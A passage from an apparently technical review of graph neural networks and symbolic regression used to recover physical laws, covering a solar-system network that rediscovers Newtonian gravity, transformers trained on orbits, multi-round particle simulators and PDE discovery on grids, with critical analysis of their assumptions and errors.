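The network gives each body $i$ one adjustable number, $\mu_i$, which stays the same in every snapshot. For each of the 465 pairs of bodies, the message function takes the two numbers and the displacement $\mathbf{r}_{ij}$ between the bodies, and returns a message with three components. It computes the message in one direction only. The message in the other direction is the same vector with the opposite sign, as Newton's third law requires of forces. The network then adds up the messages that arrive at each body and divides by that body's number:

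$$\hat{\mathbf{a}}_i = \frac{1}{\mu_i} \sum_{j \neq i} \phi^e(\mu_i, \mu_j, \mathbf{r}_{ij}), \qquad \phi^e(\mu_j, \mu_i, \mathbf{r}_{ji}) = -\,\phi^e(\mu_i, \mu_j, \mathbf{r}_{ij})$$

The division applies Newton's second law (acceleration equals force divided by mass) and replaces the learned node update function of the earlier networks. Training adjusts the numbers $\mu_i$ and the weights of the message function, a multilayer perceptron with three layers of 128 units, to reduce the error in the predicted accelerations.

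Doubling every message and every $\mu_i$ leaves the accelerations unchanged, so the accelerations determine the $\mu_i$ only up to a common factor. Lemos and colleagues set this factor by fixing the Sun's $\mu_i$ at 1, so if the other values are masses, they are in units of the Sun's mass.

### Why the messages have to be forces

A general graph network can stretch, skew or offset its messages because the node update function can undo the change, but nothing can undo it here. If the predictions are perfect, the messages to body $i$ add up to $\mu_i \mathbf{a}_i$ and the true forces add up to $m_i \mathbf{a}_i$, so the summed message is $c_i = \mu_i / m_i$ times the net force. If one sender moves while the others stay put, only its own message and force change, so each message must be $c_i$ times the force, plus at most a constant vector. The random rotations described below rule out a constant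 vector, because it would point in a fixed direction in space.

That leaves one factor per body, and the third law makes the factors equal. The two messages of a pair are opposite, and so are the two forces:

$$c_i\, \mathbf{f}_{ij} = -\,c_j\, \mathbf{f}_{ji} = c_j\, \mathbf{f}_{ij}$$

So $c_i = c_j$ for any two bodies that exert a force on each other. Every message is the force times one common factor, and every $\mu_i$ is the mass times the same factor. This also removes the ambiguity that left the receiver's mass out of the earlier gravity formulas.

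The earlier example shows how the network can learn the masses before the form of the force is known. Particles 1 and 2, with masses 2 and 1, attract each other with a force of 2, so if no other particles act on them, their accelerations are 1 and 2. The network must produce both accelerations from two messages of equal size, so $\mu_1$ has to be twice $\mu_2$.

In 2021, Lemos and colleagues also tried replacing the division with a learned second function. That network fitted the accelerations about as well, but its learned values $\mu_i$ no longer resembled masses and the formula search failed. They explain that the message function can then use any function of the mass, which the second function undoes. For example, each $\mu_i$ could be the cube of the mass. The force would then contain cube roots, which could not be expressed with the addition, subtraction, multiplication and division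 that the search allowed. They give no error figures for this variant, but it is the most direct evidence that recovering the formula depended on building in the second law.

### Rotations and very unequal numbers

Because the network uses displacements instead of positions, shifting the whole solar system cannot change the forces it predicts. Lemos and colleagues did not build in rotational symmetry, so the network had to learn that forces rotate with the system. Jespersen calls this property equivariance, in contrast to the invariance of quantities like energy, which stay the same under rotation. To teach the network equivariance, they rotated the snapshot by a random angle in three dimensions at every training step. The planets move in nearly the same plane, and the outer ones cover only part of their orbits, so without these rotations the network could have learned a force that works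 only in certain directions.

The wide range of magnitudes was another difficulty. Hyperion, the lightest of the moons, has about a 350-billionth of the Sun's mass. The network therefore stored the logarithm of each $\mu_i$, received each separation as the logarithm of the distance and two angles, and returned the logarithm of the force's magnitude. Mercury's acceleration is about 6,000 times Neptune's, so with an ordinary squared error, a 1% error for Mercury would outweigh a 100% error for Neptune. Lemos and colleagues divided each squared error by the square of the true acceleration, which gives every body equal weight.

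They also added random noise to the inputs during training to make the network more robust to its own errors when computing long trajectories. Training sometimes got stuck, and they restarted it whenever the validation loss ended above 0.5. Good runs ended near 0.05.

### How well the network predicts

Lemos and colleagues report an average error of about 0.2% on the validation data. This is a squared relative error, so the accelerations are typically off by the square root of 0.002, or about 4.5%. This average is consistent with the loss of 0.05 if the loss sums the errors of all 31 bodies.

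An orbit computed step by step from the predicted accelerations matches the data at first but departs from it after several months. Each step covers only 30 minutes, so by then the errors have accumulated over thousands of steps. Lemos and colleagues call their network simple compared with other simulators and expect a stronger one to do better.

### From the network to the formula

The formula search used 500 examples from data not used in training. Each example was a random pair of bodies at a random time, with their two learned masses, the three components of the displacement between them, their distance, and the force the network had computed. PySR searched for a formula for one component of the force, with a maximum complexity of 40, and measured fit by mean squared error.

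Among more than a hundred million formulas tested, the one with the highest score was

$$\mathbf{F} = -\frac{G\, M_1 M_2}{r^3}\,\mathbf{r}$$

which is Newton's law of gravitation. Lemos and colleagues plotted the six formulas with the highest scores and the best of the more complex ones. They then computed three years of orbits with these formulas, and Newton's had the lowest error. A formula of complexity 17 gave orbits that overlapped perfectly with those from a formula of complexity 13. Newton's law has complexity 13 if each symbol counts as 1, so the longer formula was probably the same law with a harmless addition.

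The choice of error measure is puzzling. The force between the Sun and Jupiter is about 6.5 times the next largest, between Jupiter and Io, so its square is more than 40 times the next largest square. But 500 random draws from 465 pairs include the Sun and Jupiter about once on average. If the search had used unscaled forces, its error would have depended mostly on one or two points, hardly enough to determine how the force varies with mass. The search's success suggests that Lemos and colleagues rescaled the forces first, although they don't mention it.

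The formula also gave more accurate orbits than the network it came from, even with the same learned masses. The network has small errors that vary from place to place, and a short formula can't reproduce most of them. The formula's constant can still be wrong. In 2021, Lemos and colleagues obtained a gravitational constant of 2.88 × 10⁻⁴ in units of astronomical units, solar masses and days, which is 2.7% below the true value of 2.96 × 10⁻⁴. Even this small error would make a planet starting with Earth's position and speed take about three weeks longer than a year to complete an orbit.

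### Which masses the orbits reveal

The 2021 table gives the learned mass of every body. Some of them are excellent and some are off by factors of thousands:

| Body | True mass (Suns) | Learned mass divided by true mass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jupiter | 9.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.98 |
| Earth | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.05 |
| Triton | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.00 |
| Moon | 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.14 |
| Mars | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.003 |
| Mercury | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0005 |
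| Venus | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0001 |
| Hyperion | 2.8 × 10⁻¹² | 1,000 |
| Nereid | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1,900 |
| Phoebe | 4.2 × 10⁻¹² | 91,000 |

A body's mass can be inferred only from its pull on other bodies, because under gravity the mass cancels out of the body's own acceleration. The network assigned Phoebe, a small moon of Saturn, roughly the mass of Mars, yet even this would change Saturn's acceleration by only about half a percent. Lemos and colleagues measured each body's influence by adding up its gravitational potential at all the other bodies. They reported in 2022 that the error in the logarithm of the mass tended to be smaller for bodies with more influence, with a correlation of −0.64.

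Weak influence is a less convincing explanation for Venus, whose pull on the Sun is about 13% of Jupiter's and stronger than Saturn's. Because the third law ties this pull to the learned mass, a network that learns a ten-thousandth of Venus's true mass leaves out almost all of the pull. This alone adds about 0.018 to the loss, a third of the 0.054 that Lemos and colleagues reported in 2021. Training therefore missed a clearly better fit. The logarithms may partly explain this. When a learned mass is far too small, even doubling it hardly changes the Sun's acceleration, so training gets almost no signal to increase it. Unlike Saturn, Venus also has no moons whose orbits could reveal its mass.

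Lemos and colleagues then replaced the message function with the formula and refitted the masses and the gravitational constant. The average error of the masses fell from about 9.1% to 1.6%, and the correlation with influence strengthened to −0.87. With the new values, the formula predicted the orbits as accurately as Newton's law did with the correct masses.

The two percentages are almost certainly average errors in the logarithms of the masses. In the 2021 table, the logarithms are off by 10.5% on average, close to the 9.1% of 2022. The masses themselves are off by more than 300,000% on average, mostly because of Phoebe. For a typical body here, with a hundred-millionth of the Sun's mass, a 9.1% error in the logarithm means the mass is off by a factor of about 5, and a 1.6% error means a factor of about 1.3. So the refitted masses are much better, but the paper's description of them as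 "very accurate" fits the giant planets better than a typical small moon.

The ten training runs with different starting weights also don't provide proper error bars. Lemos and colleagues concede that the spread between runs only shows where training happened to stop, and they suggest Bayesian neural networks as a possible remedy.

### What was left to discover

Lemos and colleagues say their key assumptions are symmetry under shifts and rotations and Newton's second and third laws. They add that spherical coordinates and logarithms made learning easier, and that the search favours simple formulas. They think nobody can discover a theory without some assumptions of this kind.

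These assumptions determine much of the law. If the force depends only on the displacement and the two masses, and rotates with the system, it must point along the line between the bodies. Rotating the system about that line leaves the displacement unchanged, so the force must stay unchanged too, but any sideways component would rotate. Newton's third law then requires the force to have the same strength when the two bodies swap places. The data had to determine the remaining unknown function of the distance and the two masses, showing that it is $M_1 M_2 / r^2$ and not, say, a spring force.

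The product of masses is a substantial finding because the network did not have to learn it. The network divides by $\mu_i$, so $\mu_i$ measures how strongly a body resists acceleration, but the same number did not have to determine how strongly the body attracts others. With only 31 bodies, the message function could have used each $\mu_i$ just to identify the body and stored an unrelated strength of attraction for it. A short formula in $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ would then have fitted badly.

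Wetzel and colleagues distinguish verifying that a model has learned a known concept from discovering a new one. Under that distinction, this study is a verification, and Lemos and colleagues present it as one. They already knew Newton's law when they chose the coordinates, the hidden number per body and the form of the division.

Later work on simulated data has aimed to use fewer assumptions. *AI-Newton* (2025) describes a system that is given objects, geometry, experimental settings and coordinates in space and time, but not the concepts of mass or energy. From 46 simulated mechanics experiments, it rediscovered Newton's second law and the law of gravitation.

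A network can also make errors if the data leave out bodies with significant mass. The asteroids and small moons missing from the solar system data are too light to cause a problem, but an unseen planet could. *Decomposing heterogeneous dynamical systems with graph neural networks* (2024) tested the effect of missing bodies in a simulation of 960 particles with a gravity-like attraction and hidden masses. With all the particles present, symbolic regression recovered the inverse-square law, and the learned masses matched the true ones almost perfectly. Removing particles from the training data made the results much worse, although symbolic regression still recovered the exponent of the force law very accurately.

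## What the architecture and the analyst supply

The solar system network had two of Newton's laws built in. The particle networks of 2020 and 2026 have less physics built in, because they learn both of their functions during training. But their design, their training data and the inputs to the formula search still determine much of the answer in advance.

### What is settled in advance

| Supplied in advance | What it contributes |
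| --- | --- |
| One message per pair of particles | Excludes forces that depend on three or more particles at once, and limits the search to the states of two |
| Messages that add up | Leads to the linear relation between messages and forces |
| Exact accelerations as training targets | Spares the network from estimating accelerations, and presupposes that forces change velocities |
| Noise-free states with every mass and charge | Leaves no hidden quantity to infer |
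| Random shifts of position during training | Teach the network that only relative positions matter |
| Displacement and distance as search inputs | Make forces along the line between two particles short to write |
| The list of operators | Limits which formulas the search can reach |
| A person's judgement | Settles whether a formula has the right form |

The exact accelerations help considerably, because small errors in recorded positions become large errors in estimated accelerations, as in the three-body experiments. Suppose each position has a random error of one millionth, and the recordings are 0.001 time units apart, as in the simulations of the 1/r² force. An acceleration computed from three successive positions then has an error of about 2.4, while the true acceleration of two bodies of mass 1 at a distance of 1 is only 1. Recordings ten times further apart would cut the error to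 about 0.024, but would miss much of what happens in close encounters. Tan and colleagues write of "empirical *n*-body observations", but their data come from a simulation with exact accelerations.

Cranmer and colleagues mention that one can build more symmetries into a graph network than they did. Their architecture allows a force that is stronger horizontally than vertically, so the network has to learn from the data that direction doesn't matter. The formula search gets some help with this, because a formula in $r$ treats all directions alike.

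How the force depends on distance, mass and charge clearly comes from the data. The same architecture and search inputs gave different laws for gravity, springs and charges, and even the threshold of the discontinuous force, so neither the inverse-square law nor the spring law was built in.

### Two readings of the same result

Cranmer and colleagues state their assumptions openly. Their procedure begins by designing a model whose internal structure is "well matched to the nature of the data". They argue that rules for interactions between particles or other entities can describe nearly all the physics of everyday experience, so the pairwise form is a broad assumption, not one tailored to gravity. The pairwise form also makes it possible to extract the law, since their direct search on raw data failed. Tan and colleagues likewise credit the 2020 success to "appropriate inductive biases".

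A sceptic could reply that anyone who knows that forces act between pairs, add up and cause accelerations already knows most of mechanics, leaving the method to fill in one missing function. Another experiment by Tan and colleagues shows how much the analyst can supply. They trained networks on just ten data points each from heat flow, a travelling wave and a damped oscillator, and a formula search on the trained networks returned the exact solutions. The training also penalised any departure from the known differential equation and its starting and boundary conditions, which together determine the solution without any data.

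Reviewers for NeurIPS, which published the 2020 paper by Cranmer and colleagues, raised related objections. One found the title misleading, because the method extracts natural laws rather than symbolic models from deep learning in general, and asked for other kinds of task. The same reviewer asked what would happen with noise and noted the lack of a robustness test on the simulated particles. The objection about noise still applies, because the 2026 repeat also used exact states.

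Another reviewer wanted earlier formula-search methods as a baseline. The reviewer thought these methods might fail on the dark-matter problem but could solve the Newtonian and Hamiltonian problems. If so, recovering known forces does not show that the graph network was needed. The reviewer was much more impressed by the halo formula, and knew of no earlier work that had combined neural networks with symbolic regression to look for new physical laws and taken the answers seriously. But the sharpest feature of that formula probably reflects how the analysts defined the density.

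The assumptions are more worrying because test error alone does not show when they are wrong. Comparing the errors of a network that has 100 message components with those of a bottleneck model might help. The two models have similar errors for the pairwise forces in the 2020 study, but the bottleneck model should be clearly less accurate if particles interacted in threes. Neither the 2020 nor the 2026 study includes such a case.

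### Transformers trained on planetary orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested a network with almost none of these assumptions. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, each written as a sequence of positions. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the transformer learned to predict the next bin, much as a language model predicts the next word. It received no masses or accelerations, and no part of its architecture represented a pair of bodies. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

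Vafa and colleagues then trained the transformer further to output the strength of the force on a planet. They used 9,000 systems of one star and one planet, plus two known forces from each of 1,000 test systems. Finally, they ran PySR on the predicted forces and gave it the true masses and distances. Five samples of 1,000 predictions produced five different laws, including

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1)) \qquad \text{and} \qquad F \propto \sin\Big(r + 8569.2 + \frac{1}{m_1}\Big)$$

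Three of the five do not contain the distance at all.

As a control, Vafa and colleagues replaced the transformer with a simple rule that finds the two training examples most similar in their true masses, positions and velocities, and predicts from their forces. The same search recovered Newton's law from these predictions in all five samples, so the search itself did not cause the earlier failure.

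However, the transformer had a harder task than the graph networks. The force is proportional to the planet's mass, which varied by a factor of up to 10,000, but this mass has almost no effect on the planet's own orbit, so the positions contain little information about it. For a test system, the transformer could learn the mass only from the two known forces. Vafa and colleagues also tried pairs of bodies with more similar masses, viewed from their common centre of mass, so that the motion of both bodies depends on the masses. The search then returned $F \propto m_1 / e^{r}$, which is still wrong, although it grows with one mass and weakens with distance.

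The transformer differs from the graph networks in its architecture, inputs and training targets, so the experiment cannot show which missing assumption mattered. Vafa and colleagues cite the solar system network as a success and call built-in domain knowledge a promising way to improve such models.

### A transformer that sees two positions

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, tried to find out which assumptions were missing. They found that the published transformer represented space only roughly. Each bin starts training with a random vector, so neighbouring bins are initially as unrelated as distant ones. Even after training, a linear function of these vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86.

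Liu and colleagues then trained new transformers on simpler data, with one planet orbiting a fixed star whose mass never changed. They gave the transformers actual coordinates instead of bins, and added random noise to the past positions so that the transformers would learn to cope with their own errors. They also varied how many past positions each transformer received, and looked for linear functions of its internal activations that matched either the force or the shape of the orbit.

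| Past positions | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

The transformer given 100 positions as input seems to fit an ellipse and continue it, while the one given two represents the force almost perfectly. The transformers with longer inputs predicted orbits more accurately, so accuracy again did not indicate which network represents forces best.

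Limiting the input to two positions makes this result almost inevitable. For example, suppose a planet follows a circular orbit of radius 1, where the force per unit of mass is 1, and its position is recorded every 0.2 time units. If the last two positions are (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0), a straight line continues to (1.020, 0.199), but the planet arrives at (0.980, 0.199). The difference, (−0.040, 0), is the force, (−1, 0), times 0.2². A network that predicts accurately from two positions therefore has to compute something very close to the force.

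Liu and colleagues call this a minimal assumption, that nature depends on local rules rather than a long history. It is weaker than building in Newton's laws of motion. But they chose two positions because Newtonian mechanics is a second-order theory, in which forces determine accelerations, and that is a large part of Newton's second law.

Their reply also does not fully resolve the original failure. They did not run a formula search, and they concede that their test can only find a quantity the analyst already has in mind. Because the star's mass was constant, the network never had to learn how the force depends on mass. The added assumptions clearly change what the transformer represents, but nobody has yet shown in this setting that they lead to a correct formula.

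### Simulators with several rounds of messages

One reviewer of the 2020 paper asked how the method would fit and combine formulas for a network with several layers of messages. The networks in the paper's experiments pass messages only once, so the question didn't arise there. It applies to the multi-round simulator of water, sand and goop that Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues built in the same year. In that simulator, an encoder turns each particle's state into a vector of 128 numbers before the first round, and a decoder turns the vector into an acceleration after the last round.

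Suppose particle 2 is close to particles 1 and 3, but particles 1 and 3 are too far apart to exchange messages. In the first round, particle 3 sends a message to particle 2. In the second, particle 2's message to particle 1 can depend on particle 3's position. The argument for linear messages no longer applies, because it relies on changing one message at a time, and moving particle 3 also changes what particle 2 sends.

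This simulator would not fit the argument well even with a single message round. Each learned function in the encoder and in the message rounds ends with layer normalization, which rescales its 128 outputs to a standard average and spread. Doubling the force therefore cannot just double the length of the message vector. One component could still scale with the force over a limited range, but the others would have to change to compensate.

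The training target also includes a correction that is not part of the physics. Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues added small random errors to the input velocities and adjusted the target accelerations to correct for them. This keeps long simulations stable, but a formula fitted to the network would describe the physics and the error correction together.

The number of formulas is another obstacle. Ten rounds, each with its own functions, would require fitting 1,280 message components and 1,280 node components. Each message component would depend on up to 384 numbers, while the two-dimensional search in 2020 had seven inputs. Using fewer rounds would make the network easier to interpret, but Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues found that the number of rounds was one of the main influences on long-term accuracy.

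Two other experiments by Tan and colleagues suggest what to expect from encoded states. In one, they hid the Lorenz system, three short equations with chaotic solutions, inside high-dimensional data. Their network compressed the data with a linear encoder and learned the motion in the compressed coordinates. The fitted formulas were not the Lorenz equations, partly because the encoder had learned different coordinates. But after a linear transformation they reproduced the system's two-lobed shape, and they predicted better than the network over 200 new trajectories. So a formula can simulate a system well without being a recognisable law. The encoder for water and sand is nonlinear, which would make it harder to translate a formula back into positions and velocities.

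In the other experiment, researchers replaced parts of a language model with formulas. They first compressed the high-dimensional vectors to make the search possible, and this compression caused nearly all the loss in accuracy. For a simulator with 128 numbers per particle, reducing the vectors may therefore be a bigger problem than finding the formulas.

### Differential equations on a grid

*Symbolic Graph Networks for Robust PDE Discovery from Noisy Sparse Data* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to fields, such as the height of a wave or the velocity of a fluid. These fields obey partial differential equations (PDEs), which relate the change at a point to how the field varies around it. Each node is a point on a 32 × 32 grid, and nearby points exchange messages with one or two components. Chen and colleagues added noise of up to 10%, smoothed the data, trained the network,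 and used PySR to fit the message function and then the node update function. The node formula could include position, time and the estimated slopes of the field.

For a standing wave with 0.2% noise, the search returned

$$u = \sin(3.1416\,x)\,\sin(3.1416\,y)\,\cos(3.1416\,t)$$

with a mean squared error of about 10⁻¹⁰. This is the particular wave that generated the data, not the wave equation, so it would be wrong for any other starting shape. It also contains no messages. The search could take this shortcut because it had $x$, $y$ and $t$ as inputs. Without noise, the error was much higher, at 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, so luck in the search seems to matter more than a little noise. At 10% noise the error was 0.078, not far below the 0.125 that a prediction of zero everywhere would give.

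The next test was a packet of material that drifts with a current while it spreads out. At 0.5% noise, the formula for the next time step was

$$u_{\text{new}} \approx u - 0.004\,(u_x + 0.51\,u_y - u)$$

where $u_x$ and $u_y$ are the slopes in the two directions. The current is twice as fast along $x$ as along $y$, so the factor of 0.51 is right. The formula has no term for the spreading, and it contains a growth term that the true equation lacks.

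The growth term may still be correct for these data. In the solution Chen and colleagues print, the packet widens but its peak never drops, so the total amount of material grows by 22% to 40% per unit of time. The time steps appear to be about 0.02 long, which makes the growth term in the formula about 20% per unit of time. If the data follow the printed solution, the growth term reflects a mistake in the setup.

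Chen and colleagues compared their results with PDE-Net 2.0, an earlier network that estimates slopes with learned filters. On noise-free data, PDE-Net 2.0 gave 0.71 and 1.42 for the two current terms, against true values of 0.18 and 0.09. Swapping the two axes and dividing by 7.9 makes the current terms match to two decimal places and gives spreading terms of 0.002 and 0.003, close to the true 0.002. The error looks like a mix-up of axes and units, so the comparison is weak evidence that the graph network is better.

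The last test used the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, with a pattern of vortices that keeps its shape and loses about 1% of its speed per time step. At 0.1% noise, the search measured this decay accurately, finding a factor of 0.990056 per step compared with the true 0.990050. But in this pattern, the pressure exactly cancels the effect of the fluid carrying itself along, so the data do not show the effects of the terms that make fluid flow difficult. The messages contribute almost nothing to the formula, and the noise-free version does not use them at all.

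Chen and colleagues warn that such small messages may miss subtle effects. They also warn that combining information from neighbouring points can blur sharp fronts such as shock waves, which none of their three test fields contain because all are smooth.
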